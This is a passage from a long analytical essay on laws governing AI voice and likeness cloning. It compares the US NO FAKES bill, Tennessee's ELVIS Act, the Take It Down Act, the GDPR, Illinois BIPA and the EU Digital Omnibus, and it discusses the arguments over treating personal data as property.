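The comedian can then send a counter-notice, which the sponsors added to the 2026 version to protect speech. The comedian must sign it by hand before a notary in person, provide an address and telephone number that go to the senator's office, explain under penalty of perjury why the video is lawful, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform does not have to restore the video. If it "opts to" do so, it must wait at least 14 days, and must take the video down again if the senator sues. Under the American copyright procedure that the bill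 loosely follows, the uploader can sign electronically, and a platform has to put the material back within 10 to 14 business days to keep its protection against claims by the uploader.

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) quotes Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, who calls the counter-notice system "unworkable" and says the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful material. She is right about the incentive. It is hard to see why complainants can sign on a phone while those replying must visit a notary, particularly when the disputed material is a joke about this week's news.

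Supporters of the NO FAKES Act reply that it also punishes bad complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a takedown notice owes $25,000, or the actual losses plus legal costs if those come to more. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies counts as knowing misrepresentation. This duty is stricter than the one copyright complainants have faced in practice, and it should deter some reckless complaints. However, someone whose material was wrongly removed would have to sue to enforce it, and the same $25,000 penalty applies to a careless counter-notice. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026), in the country music trade publication MusicRow, sets out a further argument from supporters, that a single national rule with a safe harbour for prompt removal will reduce litigation.

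YouTube and TikTok support the bill, which is decent evidence that large platforms can run the system. Their support is not much evidence about how the bill would affect users' speech, because a platform loses very little when it wrongly removes one video.

Sponsors could meet many of these complaints by letting uploaders sign electronically and by extending the reasonable-mistake rule to satire and news, but they would still face an objection to ownership itself. Under the bill, labelling a clip as AI-generated or unauthorised is no defence. A law against deception would give such a label considerable weight, because a viewer who reads it is not deceived. An ownership right prohibits the unauthorised use itself, so a clearly labelled replica that deceives nobody can still cost its maker $5,000 unless an exception applies.

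American judges have already been sceptical of laws in this area. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The man who challenged it had made a parody campaign advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. NO FAKES is easier to defend because it exempts satire, leaves enforcement to private suits and is not limited to election speech. A court would probably still question why its exceptions are so hard for an uploader to use.

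### Progress in Congress

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Blackburn's office calls the vote unanimous, and no objection was recorded, but Roll Call reports that Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about speech. Padilla also wanted the duties on music streaming services, game developers and smaller platforms to fit those businesses better. SAG-AFTRA had gathered more than 16,000 signatures in support of the bill.

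*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations during part of the summer in which the Trump administration would accept NO FAKES, the Kids Online Safety Act and age-verification rules in return for a federal law blocking state regulation of AI. Blackburn led the talks on the Senate side, but they did not produce a deal.

On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, he said the bill was not ready and asked whether it might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who is the bill's lead sponsor, called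 it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

The bill already partly protects the examples Cruz raised. The Onion is clearly a bona fide satirist and would have a strong defence. The president's videos are a harder case because some mock opponents, while others simply show people doing things they never did. Cruz had let the bill through in committee and offered to work with Blackburn on changes, so his objection may be negotiable. The sponsors have little time left to negotiate, because the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced if both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

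### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect in July 2024, before Congress had acted, and supplied some of the ideas in NO FAKES. It extended a 1984 publicity law to cover a person's voice. The protection applies to any sound that listeners can identify with a particular individual, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. A human soundalike can therefore violate the act, and Midler and Waits would both have had a claim under it.

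The ELVIS Act applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. It also covers suppliers of software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. The federal NO FAKES bill covers fewer tools, because it requires a "specifically identified" target and adds a separate protection for general-purpose software. Both let record labels enforce the right for their artists.

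The two differ more on ownership. In Tennessee the right is freely assignable, so a living singer can sell it outright, an arrangement Rothman criticises. After death it lasts ten years and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially, with no seventy-year limit. Tennessee has no notice procedure or table of fixed damages. The claimant recovers actual damages and the infringer's profits, which may be very little for an unknown voice.

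Suing a platform under the ELVIS Act is also less certain than suing under a federal right would be, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity claims count as intellectual property under Section 230. The court that covers Pennsylvania has held that they do, but the court that covers California has rejected that reading. Congress could settle the matter by passing NO FAKES.

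The bill would leave the ELVIS Act standing. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 or that cover sexually explicit or election-related replicas. New replica laws in Illinois and California took effect a day before that cut-off, so the narrator could still sue under Illinois law as well. Bos complains that the bill fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised, and the text supports her on this point, because it mainly stops states from adding new rules.

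### Denmark and Cyprus

The Danish government announced in June 2025 that it would amend the Copyright Act to deal with deepfakes, and it published a draft the following month. The draft would require consent before anyone makes available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics, including their appearance and voice. Performers would get a further right against imitations of their performances. Protection would last until fifty years after the person's death. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that could cause serious harm.

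Denmark's draft bill was due to take effect on 31 March 2026. Later accounts conflict on whether parliament has passed it and when it applies, so it is safest to treat it as a proposal. Cyprus, another EU member, has adopted its own law.

Despite its place in the Copyright Act, the Danish protection looks more like a continental personality right than an American property right. Its core requirement is the consent of the person imitated, whether or not they are famous. The draft has no equivalent of the federal bill's fixed sums, and a Danish claimant would recover compensation under the country's general rules. The Berlin court's award to Manfred Lehmann, based on the licence fee he could have charged, gives a rough idea of the amounts European judges are likely to think appropriate.

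EU countries also need to legislate less than Congress does, because the Digital Services Act already requires platforms across the Union to accept notices of illegal content, give uploaders reasons for a removal and, except for small firms, hear their complaints. National law determines what is illegal. Once a country makes it unlawful to publish a replica without consent, people can report replicas through platforms' existing channels, and uploaders can object without a notary. A platform that breaks the Act's rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and none of the fine goes to the victim.

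### The Take It Down Act

Raw Story reports that when Cruz blocked NO FAKES, he pointed out that his own bill on sexually explicit images was the only major AI-related bill to have become law in this Congress. He sponsored that law, the Take It Down Act, with Amy Klobuchar, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

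Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person depicted does not have to prove ownership or show that the image had commercial value. Nobody can license, inherit or sell this protection.

The Act therefore requires faster removal than NO FAKES and gives uploaders fewer safeguards. It has no counter-notice, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. The free-speech objection is at least as strong against this design, though the Act covers a much narrower category of content, and lawful satire seldom depends on a realistic sexual image of a real person.

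Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act for missing the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it, so a person whose request goes unanswered depends on the agency to act and receives no fixed sum if it does. The Act does not help the narrator either, because a fake endorsement is not an intimate image.

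## The case for data protection

The NO FAKES bill would not prohibit a developer from scraping 40 hours of a narrator's recordings, whereas data protection law applies as soon as the developer copies the first file. Defenders of data protection, including European regulators, privacy scholars and civil liberties groups, think the law should apply that early and that the burden should fall on whoever holds the data.

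Supporters of data protection begin with how little people know about who has their information. In 2013 the American law professor Daniel Solove argued that nobody can manage their privacy one decision at a time, because too many organisations hold data about each person and much of the harm comes from combining pieces that seemed harmless separately. Someone relying on a property right has to discover a misuse before suing over it, which took Lehrman three years. The GDPR instead requires a company to have a legal ground before it uses personal data, and to be able to demonstrate that ground to a regulator even if the person never finds out about the use.

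Early action matters more for a face or a voice than for most information. In its findings, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) contrasts biometrics with social security numbers, which people can change after a theft. A person whose biometrics leak cannot change them and "has no recourse".

Data protection law also applies regardless of the market value of a person's face, which for most people is close to nothing. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI under BIPA in 2020, the other claimants included groups that support sex workers and survivors of domestic violence. Clearview had scraped billions of photographs and measured the faces in them so that its customers could identify strangers. A woman hiding from a violent ex-husband needs the company not to have her face on file, and a licence fee would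 not help her.

Finally, a public authority can act for people who cannot afford to sue. In early 2026 the press reported that users of X could get its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. On 17 February the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises X for the whole EU, announced an inquiry into whether the company had a lawful basis for this processing, had built in safeguards and had assessed the risks beforehand. The people in the images did not have to hire a lawyer, prove that their likeness was valuable or identify the user who typed the prompt.

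Even early and perfect enforcement against the scraper would leave the narrator exposed. The experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that keeping a person's recordings out of training does little to prevent cloning. Defenders of data protection can answer that feeding a clip into a model is also processing, so the service that does it has duties too. A regulator can give orders to a company that runs a cloning service, but it can do very little about an open model on a laptop.

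### The GDPR and the Dublin narrator

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The EDPB lists pictures, along with names and contact details, as data that identify someone directly. An audiobook that credits its narrator by name easily qualifies. An unlabelled clip also qualifies if somebody could work out whose voice it is by means they are reasonably likely to use. Both are covered even if the narrator is obscure or anyone can buy the audiobook.

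False information about a person can be personal data, so data protection law can cover a fake endorsement as well as the recordings used to make it. The Irish inquiry into Grok relies on this view, since it concerns pictures of events that never happened.

Any company that processes the narrator's voice needs one of six legal bases, and three are relevant here.

Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it later. It suits a voice company that records an actor in a studio, but hardly suits scraping, because the scraper has no contact with the people whose data it collects. According to *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's draft guidelines effectively rule out consent for scraping.

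A contract is a valid basis for processing only if the person is a party to it and the processing is necessary to perform it. If the narrator hires a company to build a clone of their voice, the company may process the recordings for that job. The developer cannot rely on the narrator's contract with an audiobook publisher, because the developer has no contract with the narrator. The cloning company also could not rely on its contract to train a general model for other customers, since it can deliver the narrator's clone without doing so.

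That leaves legitimate interests, where the hard part is weighing the developer's interest against the narrator's, and neither side has an obviously winning argument. The developer would argue that 40 hours is a tiny part of a collection of millions and that it has no wish to reproduce this particular voice. The narrator would answer that the recordings were sold for listening, that nobody expects an audiobook to be used to train a system that competes with its narrator for work, and that the developer could have left out the few sites that sell narrated books.

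The EDPB's guidelines list steps that shift the balance towards the developer. It can use only freely accessible material, leave out certain sources by default, delete or anonymise personal data early, and make it easy for people to exercise their rights. It should also leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which sets out what automated visitors may copy. The publisher's technical settings may therefore protect the narrator better than anything the narrator does, even though the law is about individual rights.

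Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified and legitimate purposes and not to reuse them in an incompatible way. Under the GDPR, reusing the Beijing artist's audiobook recordings would be a breach, as would reusing Lehrman's "academic research" recordings, regardless of whether listeners recognised the voice. The purpose itself must also be lawful. On this point, the EDPB refers to a joint statement of February 2026 on AI-generated intimate and defamatory images of real people, which suggests that no balancing test could justify a dataset collected to make such images.

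The developer must also tell people what it is doing. If contacting everyone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, it may instead publish a notice listing the categories of data, the purposes and the sources. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the sites scraped and the dates of collection. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer that gathers twenty years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, can rely on a public notice. In the other, a developer that collects two years of discussion among 5,000 people, and has their full names and email addresses, must write to each of them. Scraping recordings by a few thousand credited audiobook narrators looks much more like the second example, while scraping the whole web, audiobooks included, looks more like the first. A developer that collects more indiscriminately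 may therefore have to do less to inform each person.

If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the narrator can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The developer must then stop processing the narrator's data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the narrator's interests. The narrator can have the data erased if the objection succeeds, if they withdraw consent and no other legal basis applies, or if they show that the processing was unlawful. Requests are normally free, and the developer has a month to respond, which it can extend in complicated cases.

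The request may fail if the developer does not know which of its files contain the narrator's voice. The GDPR does not then require it to keep extra information just to find out, and it excuses the developer from several duties, including erasure, unless the narrator supplies information that identifies them. The obvious thing to supply is a voice sample, which the developer would have to compare with its whole collection. That means processing the narrator's voice to identify them, which is the use the GDPR restricts most tightly.

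### When a voice becomes biometric data

The GDPR prohibits the processing of some kinds of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless a special exception applies. The prohibition covers biometric data only if a company processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", wording that the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) shares with the EU text. A legitimate interest is not enough to process data in this category, so a private company will usually need explicit consent.

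An ordinary voice recording is not biometric data, because nobody has measured the voice. The legislators explained the rule for photographs in a recital, a passage of the preamble that guides interpretation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, photographs count as biometric data only when somebody processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification. Otherwise, even holiday photos would need a legal exception. The same reasoning applies to voice recordings.

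Somebody must therefore have turned the recording into measurements that could single out the speaker, and must have done so to identify that speaker.

| Use of the narrator's voice | Measurements that could identify? | Purpose is to identify? | Specially protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the audiobook | No | No | No |
| A bank checks a caller against a stored voiceprint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
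| Police software searches recordings for one speaker | Yes | Yes | Yes, under a separate EU law for police |
| A cloning service makes a speaker embedding | Probably | No, the purpose is to imitate | Probably not |
| A developer sorts a dataset by speaker | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

The fourth row shows the main weakness in this part of the GDPR. A speaker embedding can identify someone as well as a fingerprint can, but if a company uses it to produce speech, the special protection probably no longer applies, leaving the ordinary rules on legitimate interests. The legislators wrote the definition with passport gates and bank security in mind, and it does not neatly cover a machine that uses a person's identity to impersonate them.

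Recordings may still contain other sensitive information, such as a speaker's illness or political opinions. The EDPB accepts that a scraper may pick up some of this by accident. It draws on a 2019 ruling about search engines to suggest that the prohibition might not apply in full if the company takes real measures to keep such data out and prevent its spread. It wants the company to analyse each case separately.

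### BIPA, section by section

The Illinois legislature passed BIPA in 2008, with support from the ACLU of Illinois, in response to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers in Illinois and elsewhere pay for groceries with a fingerprint. When the company collapsed in 2007, nobody could tell its customers what would happen to their prints.

The Act protects "biometric identifiers", which it lists as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It has no purpose test like the GDPR's, so a voiceprint is an identifier whatever the company wants it for. However, the Act doesn't define "voiceprint", and companies can dispute whether a given set of numbers is one. The Act also protects information based on an identifier if somebody uses it to identify a person.

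The Act expressly excludes photographs. Google and the photo service Shutterfly argued that this exclusion also covered face scans made from photographs, since the Act leaves out information derived from excluded items. In 2017 federal judges in Chicago rejected the argument in both cases. The Act lists a scan of face geometry as an identifier and does not limit how a company makes the scan.

Section 15 imposes the duties. It binds any "private entity", which includes individuals.

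Under subsection (a), anyone who possesses identifiers must publish a written policy with a schedule for destroying them. The holder must destroy the identifiers once they have served their original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the holder, whichever comes first. The drafters evidently had customers in mind. The narrator never interacted with the developer, so only the first limit applies, and a developer could argue that it is never finished with its training data.

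Under subsection (b), the Act's central provision, a company must take three steps before obtaining a person's identifier. It must tell them in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, state the specific purpose and how long it will keep it, and receive a written release. The release can be signed electronically, and an employer may require one as a condition of the job. A company cannot rely on a legitimate interest instead, so a scraper that never contacts people cannot comply. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is a property rule, which gives the Illinois narrator a veto over voiceprints and face scans that the Dublin narrator lacks.

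Subsection (c) forbids anyone who possesses an identifier to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it. Unlike the rule on disclosure, this ban has no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop the narrator from licensing their own voiceprint through a voice company, even for a handsome fee, because the company would be profiting from it. In a 2021 case against Microsoft, a federal court in Seattle read the ban more narrowly. It held that a company violates the ban only if it gives somebody access to the biometric data in return for something of value, or sells a product that incorporates the data so closely that selling the product spreads them. A voice marketplace could try to avoid the ban under that reading by selling only finished speech and keeping the embedding on its own servers. It is uncertain whether this would work, since the speech is worth buying only because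 of the embedding. Performers' unions and privacy campaigners therefore want different things from the law. Unions want their members to be able to sell the use of their voices on good terms, whereas subsection (c) treats the sale itself as the danger.

Subsection (d) allows a company to disclose an identifier only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. Subsection (e) requires the company to keep identifiers reasonably secure, and to protect them at least as strictly as its other confidential information.

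Section 20 of the Act lets "any person aggrieved" sue. They may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. They may also recover legal fees and obtain a court order. The fixed sums are the same whether or not the person is famous.

### Rosenbach v. Six Flags

For a decade, it was unclear whether a person could be "aggrieved" before suffering any harm. In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park north of Chicago for her 14-year-old son Alexander, who was going there on a school trip. He had to have his thumb scanned to collect it. The park gave the family nothing in writing and did not ask for a release. Alexander did not go back, and the park kept his thumbprint.

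Rosenbach sued. Six Flags replied that nobody had stolen or misused the print, so Alexander had lost nothing, and an appeals court agreed that a violation alone was not enough. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed in January 2019. It noted that when the legislature wants to require actual damage, it writes that into the statute, as it had in the state's consumer fraud law, and that in Illinois law "aggrieved" had long meant that someone had infringed a person's legal right. The court reasoned that a company that skips the procedure takes away the person's power to refuse, and it regarded that loss as a real injury. It added that making people wait for a further injury would defeat the law's purpose of preventing harm.

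The decision gave the argument for early protection legal force, since a claimant now needs to show only that the company took the identifier without the required notice and release. Such claims also suit class actions far better than ownership claims do, because every visitor who scanned a thumb at the same gate has the same complaint. Federal courts, which the US Constitution limits to cases of concrete injury, have largely followed the decision. In 2020 the federal appeals court for Illinois held that collecting a fingerprint without that notice and release is a concrete injury.

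The obvious criticism is that the remedy can bear no relation to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a White Castle manager's case over fingerprint scans at work, that every scan gives rise to a new claim. The company estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method, and one for repeated disclosure to the same recipient. Canter (2026), a privacy lawyer who defends companies, reports that in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois applied this limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed. Businesses still complain about the fixed sums, but it is much harder to call $1,000 per person ruinous than $1,000 per scan. If the sums were lower, a rich company could choose to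 pay them instead of asking for consent.

### Where these laws stop

The GDPR does not cover the dead, though member states may pass their own rules, and Denmark applies its data protection law for ten years after death. A voice company could therefore scrape a late actor's films without breaching the GDPR, as long as the recordings held nobody else's data. Supporters reply that data protection exists to let living people control what others know and do about them, and that an estate's interest in future income is a different matter. That answer is coherent, but it does not address the distress of a widow who hears her husband's cloned voice in an insurance advertisement. In much of Europe she would have to rely on personality rights, which heirs can enforce in some countries.

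The GDPR also exempts people acting in a purely personal or household capacity. A teenager who clones a classmate's voice and plays the result to two friends is probably outside it. If the teenager posts the clip publicly, the exemption no longer applies, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that putting information about people on a website open to everyone is not a private activity. The stranger who posted three endorsements of the Dublin narrator is therefore a controller with the same basic duties as a company. Firms that supply the means for private use also remain covered, so a cloning website cannot rely on its customers' exemption. BIPA has no household exemption. If a clone involves a voiceprint, a hobbyist in Illinois needs a written release and, if subsection (a) is read literally, a published retention schedule, though enforcement against a teenager seems very unlikely.

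Article 85 of the GDPR requires each EU country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism, art, literature and academic work from most of the rules where necessary. The Court of Justice interprets "journalism" broadly. In 2019 it held that a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube might qualify, if his only aim was to inform the public. A satirist who clones a minister's voice will therefore often have a defence, but its scope depends on the country. This is vaguer than the list of exceptions in NO FAKES, but the GDPR has no automatic takedown system in which platforms remove content before checking whether the complaint is justified. BIPA needs fewer such exceptions because it does not cover photographs or ordinary recordings, so it does not stop newspapers from printing pictures of people's faces.

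That freedom comes with a limit, since BIPA protects identifiers and gives no right over likeness as such. If the stranger in Illinois makes a fake video by a method that measures the narrator's face, the narrator may have a claim over the measurement, but there may be no claim if an equally convincing video comes from a system that works directly on the pixels. BIPA would not have helped Bette Midler either, because the advertisers hired a singer and never measured Midler's voice. The Act also excludes state and local government, their contractors while working for them, many financial institutions, and information captured from patients in a health care setting.

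Both laws have limited territorial reach. Illinois courts apply the state's statutes only to events that took place primarily and substantially in Illinois, so a developer that scrapes from California will argue that BIPA does not apply. The GDPR applies to a company without an office in the EU only if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people there or to monitoring their behaviour. A small American laboratory that scrapes a Dublin narrator's recordings and sells nothing in Europe may fall outside it.

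### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now considering changes to the GDPR that would favour AI developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two laws amending many existing ones. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can rest on legitimate interests, and to tolerate leftover sensitive data in training sets. The Commission also wanted information to stop counting as personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. That last change could have mattered a great deal for unlabelled voice recordings, because a developer with 6 million hours of unnamed speakers might have argued that most of the recordings were not personal data in its hands.

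The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition in February 2026 and saw no need for the AI article, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026). EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that dropped the definition. By April the national governments, which negotiate in the Council, had also turned against the AI article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final.

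It lasted about five months. In September a draft leaked from Ireland, which had taken over the Council's presidency, and it restored the article as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European teachers' unions, complains that the draft also dropped safeguards the Commission had included, among them an exclusion for children. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as simplification.

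| Point | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
| AI development as a legitimate interest | Yes | Yes |
| Objecting to AI training | Unconditional right | Existing right, on grounds of one's particular situation |
| Sensitive data in AI training | Leftover data tolerated | Allowed with safeguards |

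White adds in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would also allow companies to use biometric data to verify identity, subject to safeguards. These might resemble the conditions in an earlier draft from May, which Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes. Under that draft, people would decide when and how a company uses their biometrics and could delete them at any time, and the company could not read the data in decrypted form. A fingerprint stored on one's own phone would meet these conditions, but a voice company's library of embeddings would not.

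Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the campaign group noyb, calls the Council's AI article "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful if a company does it "in the context of AI", including data that people typed into social media decades ago. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a milder change, under which AI training would still rest on the GDPR's existing article on legal bases and people would keep their right to object. noyb answers that those safeguards already apply to every company, so repeating them adds nothing.

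noyb is right about the safeguards but probably overstates the change for scraped recordings, since developers already rely on legitimate interests and the EDPB's guidelines accept this in principle. The change would come in the weighing. EDRi warns that such an article could be read as a presumption that large-scale reuse is lawful, which would weaken purpose limitation and the right to object. The Dublin narrator would still have an argument about audiobooks and competing machines, but would have to make it against a developer whose interest the legislature had already endorsed. Losing the unconditional right to object matters more. With it, the narrator could have sent one message and had the developer stop, with no reasons given and nothing to weigh. That would have given Dublin something close to the Illinois veto, although only after the scraping.

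The two accounts also disagree about Germany, which noyb lists as a supporter and Rudl reports as voting against, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported objections concerned cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may have accepted the AI article while rejecting the package.

None of these changes to the GDPR is law. The Council cannot begin negotiations until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

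The package's other half, which amends the EU's AI Act, became law in July 2026. It bans AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, including nudifier apps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the measure in June, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Because the ban regulates products, the person in the picture does not have to own anything, and the regulator does not have to ask whose data the app processed.

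## The dispute over making personal data property

The Digital Omnibus shows how quickly legislators can offer a data protection right and then withdraw it. Some American lawyers and economists have long wanted to give people firmer control by making personal data the property of the person it describes, an idea that legal scholars call propertization. Such a right would go further than ownership of a voice or likeness. It would apply to the recordings on a developer's servers even if nobody made an imitation from them, and to other personal data that companies collect, such as shopping records and medical histories.

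### Bargaining before taking

In 1967 Alan Westin, an American privacy scholar, suggested that the law should define personal information as property. In 1971 the law professor Arthur Miller dismissed the notion as "facile and legalistic". The idea returned in the 1990s, when companies had begun to record what people did online and Congress seemed unlikely to pass a general privacy law. Courts did not support it. In 1996 a judge in Virginia rejected Ram Avrahami's claim that he owned his name and that a news magazine could not rent it to direct marketers.

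*Privacy As Intellectual Property?* (Samuelson, 2000) sets out the economic case for making personal data property before criticising it. A company that sells a customer's details keeps all the proceeds, but the customer is harmed if the details reach a thief or a prospective employer. The customer will rarely find out which company was responsible, and so cannot respond by shopping elsewhere. The company therefore collects and sells too much. If it had to buy the data first, it would bear some of the cost of that harm and might collect less.

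The law professor Lawrence Lessig made the best-known case for treating personal data as property in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, he wanted a property rule in place of a liability rule, so that a company would have to bargain with people before taking their data. A court that sets compensation afterwards cannot know how much a particular person minded, whereas someone who bargains first can name a high price or refuse. Lessig expected software to keep the cost of bargaining low. He pointed to the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard then in development, which would let a browser compare a site's data practices with its user's wishes and negotiate on the user's behalf.

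Kenneth Laudon, a professor of information systems, was one of the few supporters to work out how a market in personal data would operate. In his scheme, which Samuelson describes, people would deposit their information in local banks. The banks would pool it, sell "baskets" of it on a national exchange for fixed periods, take a fee, and share out the remaining proceeds. Each person would have an account number, and the system would notify the account whenever somebody bought a basket containing their name.

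By 2018 the argument had moved from privacy towards income. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, proposed treating the data people generate at least partly as work that deserves pay, instead of as something technology companies can collect for free. Two members of the group, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, blame the lack of pay on a lack of competing buyers. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, they describe the large platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can hold the price down and buy less than a competitive market would. Their remedies include more competition, rules that shift ownership of data to users, a possible "minimum data wage", and data labor unions that could call strikes and certify the quality of their members' data.

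Speakers would earn modest sums for their voice data. If Zyphra had paid $10 for each of the 6.1 million hours of speech it used to train ZONOS3-Mini, it would have spent $61 million, and a narrator who supplied 40 hours would have earned $400, the same amount Sage got for a single job on Fiverr.

### After the first sale

Samuelson's main objection concerns resale. Property law generally favours a buyer's freedom to resell to anyone, as with a used car. A person might happily let one company use their data for one purpose, and have a fair idea of what that use is worth, but nobody can put a price on every later use by every later buyer. A buyer may also insist on acquiring all of the person's rights, which would prevent the person from selling the same data to anyone else.

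Governments have sometimes used property rights to make a thing scarcer, as with tradable permits to pollute. Samuelson points out that those permits work because companies can trade them freely, but that people who care about privacy want to prevent free trade in personal data.

The Beijing voice artist, whose recordings passed down a chain of this kind, could still sue companies she had never dealt with, because her personality right in her voice did not transfer with the copyright. Samuelson considered a similar right for personal data, modelled on authors' moral rights. In countries that recognise these rights, a sculptor who has sold a statue can make a later owner take red ribbons off its neck if they damage the sculptor's reputation. Samuelson thought American law was too hostile to moral rights for this to succeed. She preferred licences with default terms borrowed from trade secrets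 law. Under these terms, a company that received data for one purpose would not be allowed to use them for another, or pass them on, unless the person agreed.

Her objection defeats a right that can be transferred as freely as title to a car. It is much weaker if the legislature restricts transfer from the start, as the sponsors of NO FAKES have done by preventing living people from selling their right outright. (Tennessee's legislators allowed such sales.) Samuelson answers that property law seldom includes a strong rule against transfer, so a legislature that wants one may do better with some other kind of law. This dispute is partly about labels, but labels can affect behaviour. In *Privacy as Property?*, Solove warns that companies may feel entitled to use data more widely once they think they have bought them. He also doubts that people can value their data accurately, so they may sell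 too cheaply.

### Would owners sell?

Making personal data property might also increase the trade in it that supporters hope to restrain. Litman (2000), in *Information Privacy/Information Property*, observes that the law protects bodies from assault and reputations from lies without treating either as property. In her view, legislators turn something into property when they want to make it easier to sell. One of her examples is the General Allotment Act of 1887, which divided reservation land into parcels for individual Native Americans, who would later own them outright. Over the next 48 years, Native Americans lost 90 million acres.

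Litman expected the same to happen to personal data, only faster. Shoppers would sign away their rights for a supermarket discount card, and readers would do so by clicking "I accept" on a newspaper's website. The buyers would then hold exclusive rights, which would make each item of data more valuable to them and give them a reason to collect more.

She did not expect bargaining software to help either. Customers could already have stated their preferences by ticking a box on a credit card application, but banks did not offer the box because honouring it would cost them money. In her example, a browser asks a bank not to reuse its owner's data, the bank declines to issue a card, and the same thing happens at another bank. Bargaining has taken the customer almost no effort, but the customer still has no card. Later events have supported her view. The web's standards body adopted P3P in 2002,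 few sites used it properly, and the body declared it obsolete in 2018.

The policy analyst Jim Harper replies from a market perspective in Techdirt's *Giving People Property Rights In Data Will Not Solve Privacy, But…*. He says that people who keep trading their data for free services may simply be getting "what they want", and that most proposals for new property rights are information regulation in disguise. He would leave people to manage their privacy with the property and contract rights they already have. His argument is fair for discount cards but weaker when people cannot know what they are selling. Litman notes that many people see no need for privacy until they have something to hide, and someone who recorded telephone menus fifteen years ago could hardly have asked for a price that reflected voice cloning.

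Her prediction needs adjusting for scraped recordings. A scraper has no contact with the narrator, so it cannot ask the narrator to click to transfer the rights, and a property right would at least make taking the recordings unlawful. But the scraper could then buy the rights from sites that host podcasts, videos and audiobooks, which could put a transfer of rights in their terms of use. The narrator's publisher could demand the same transfer in its next contract. Under the GDPR, consent obtained this way would often be invalid, and the narrator could withdraw even valid consent.

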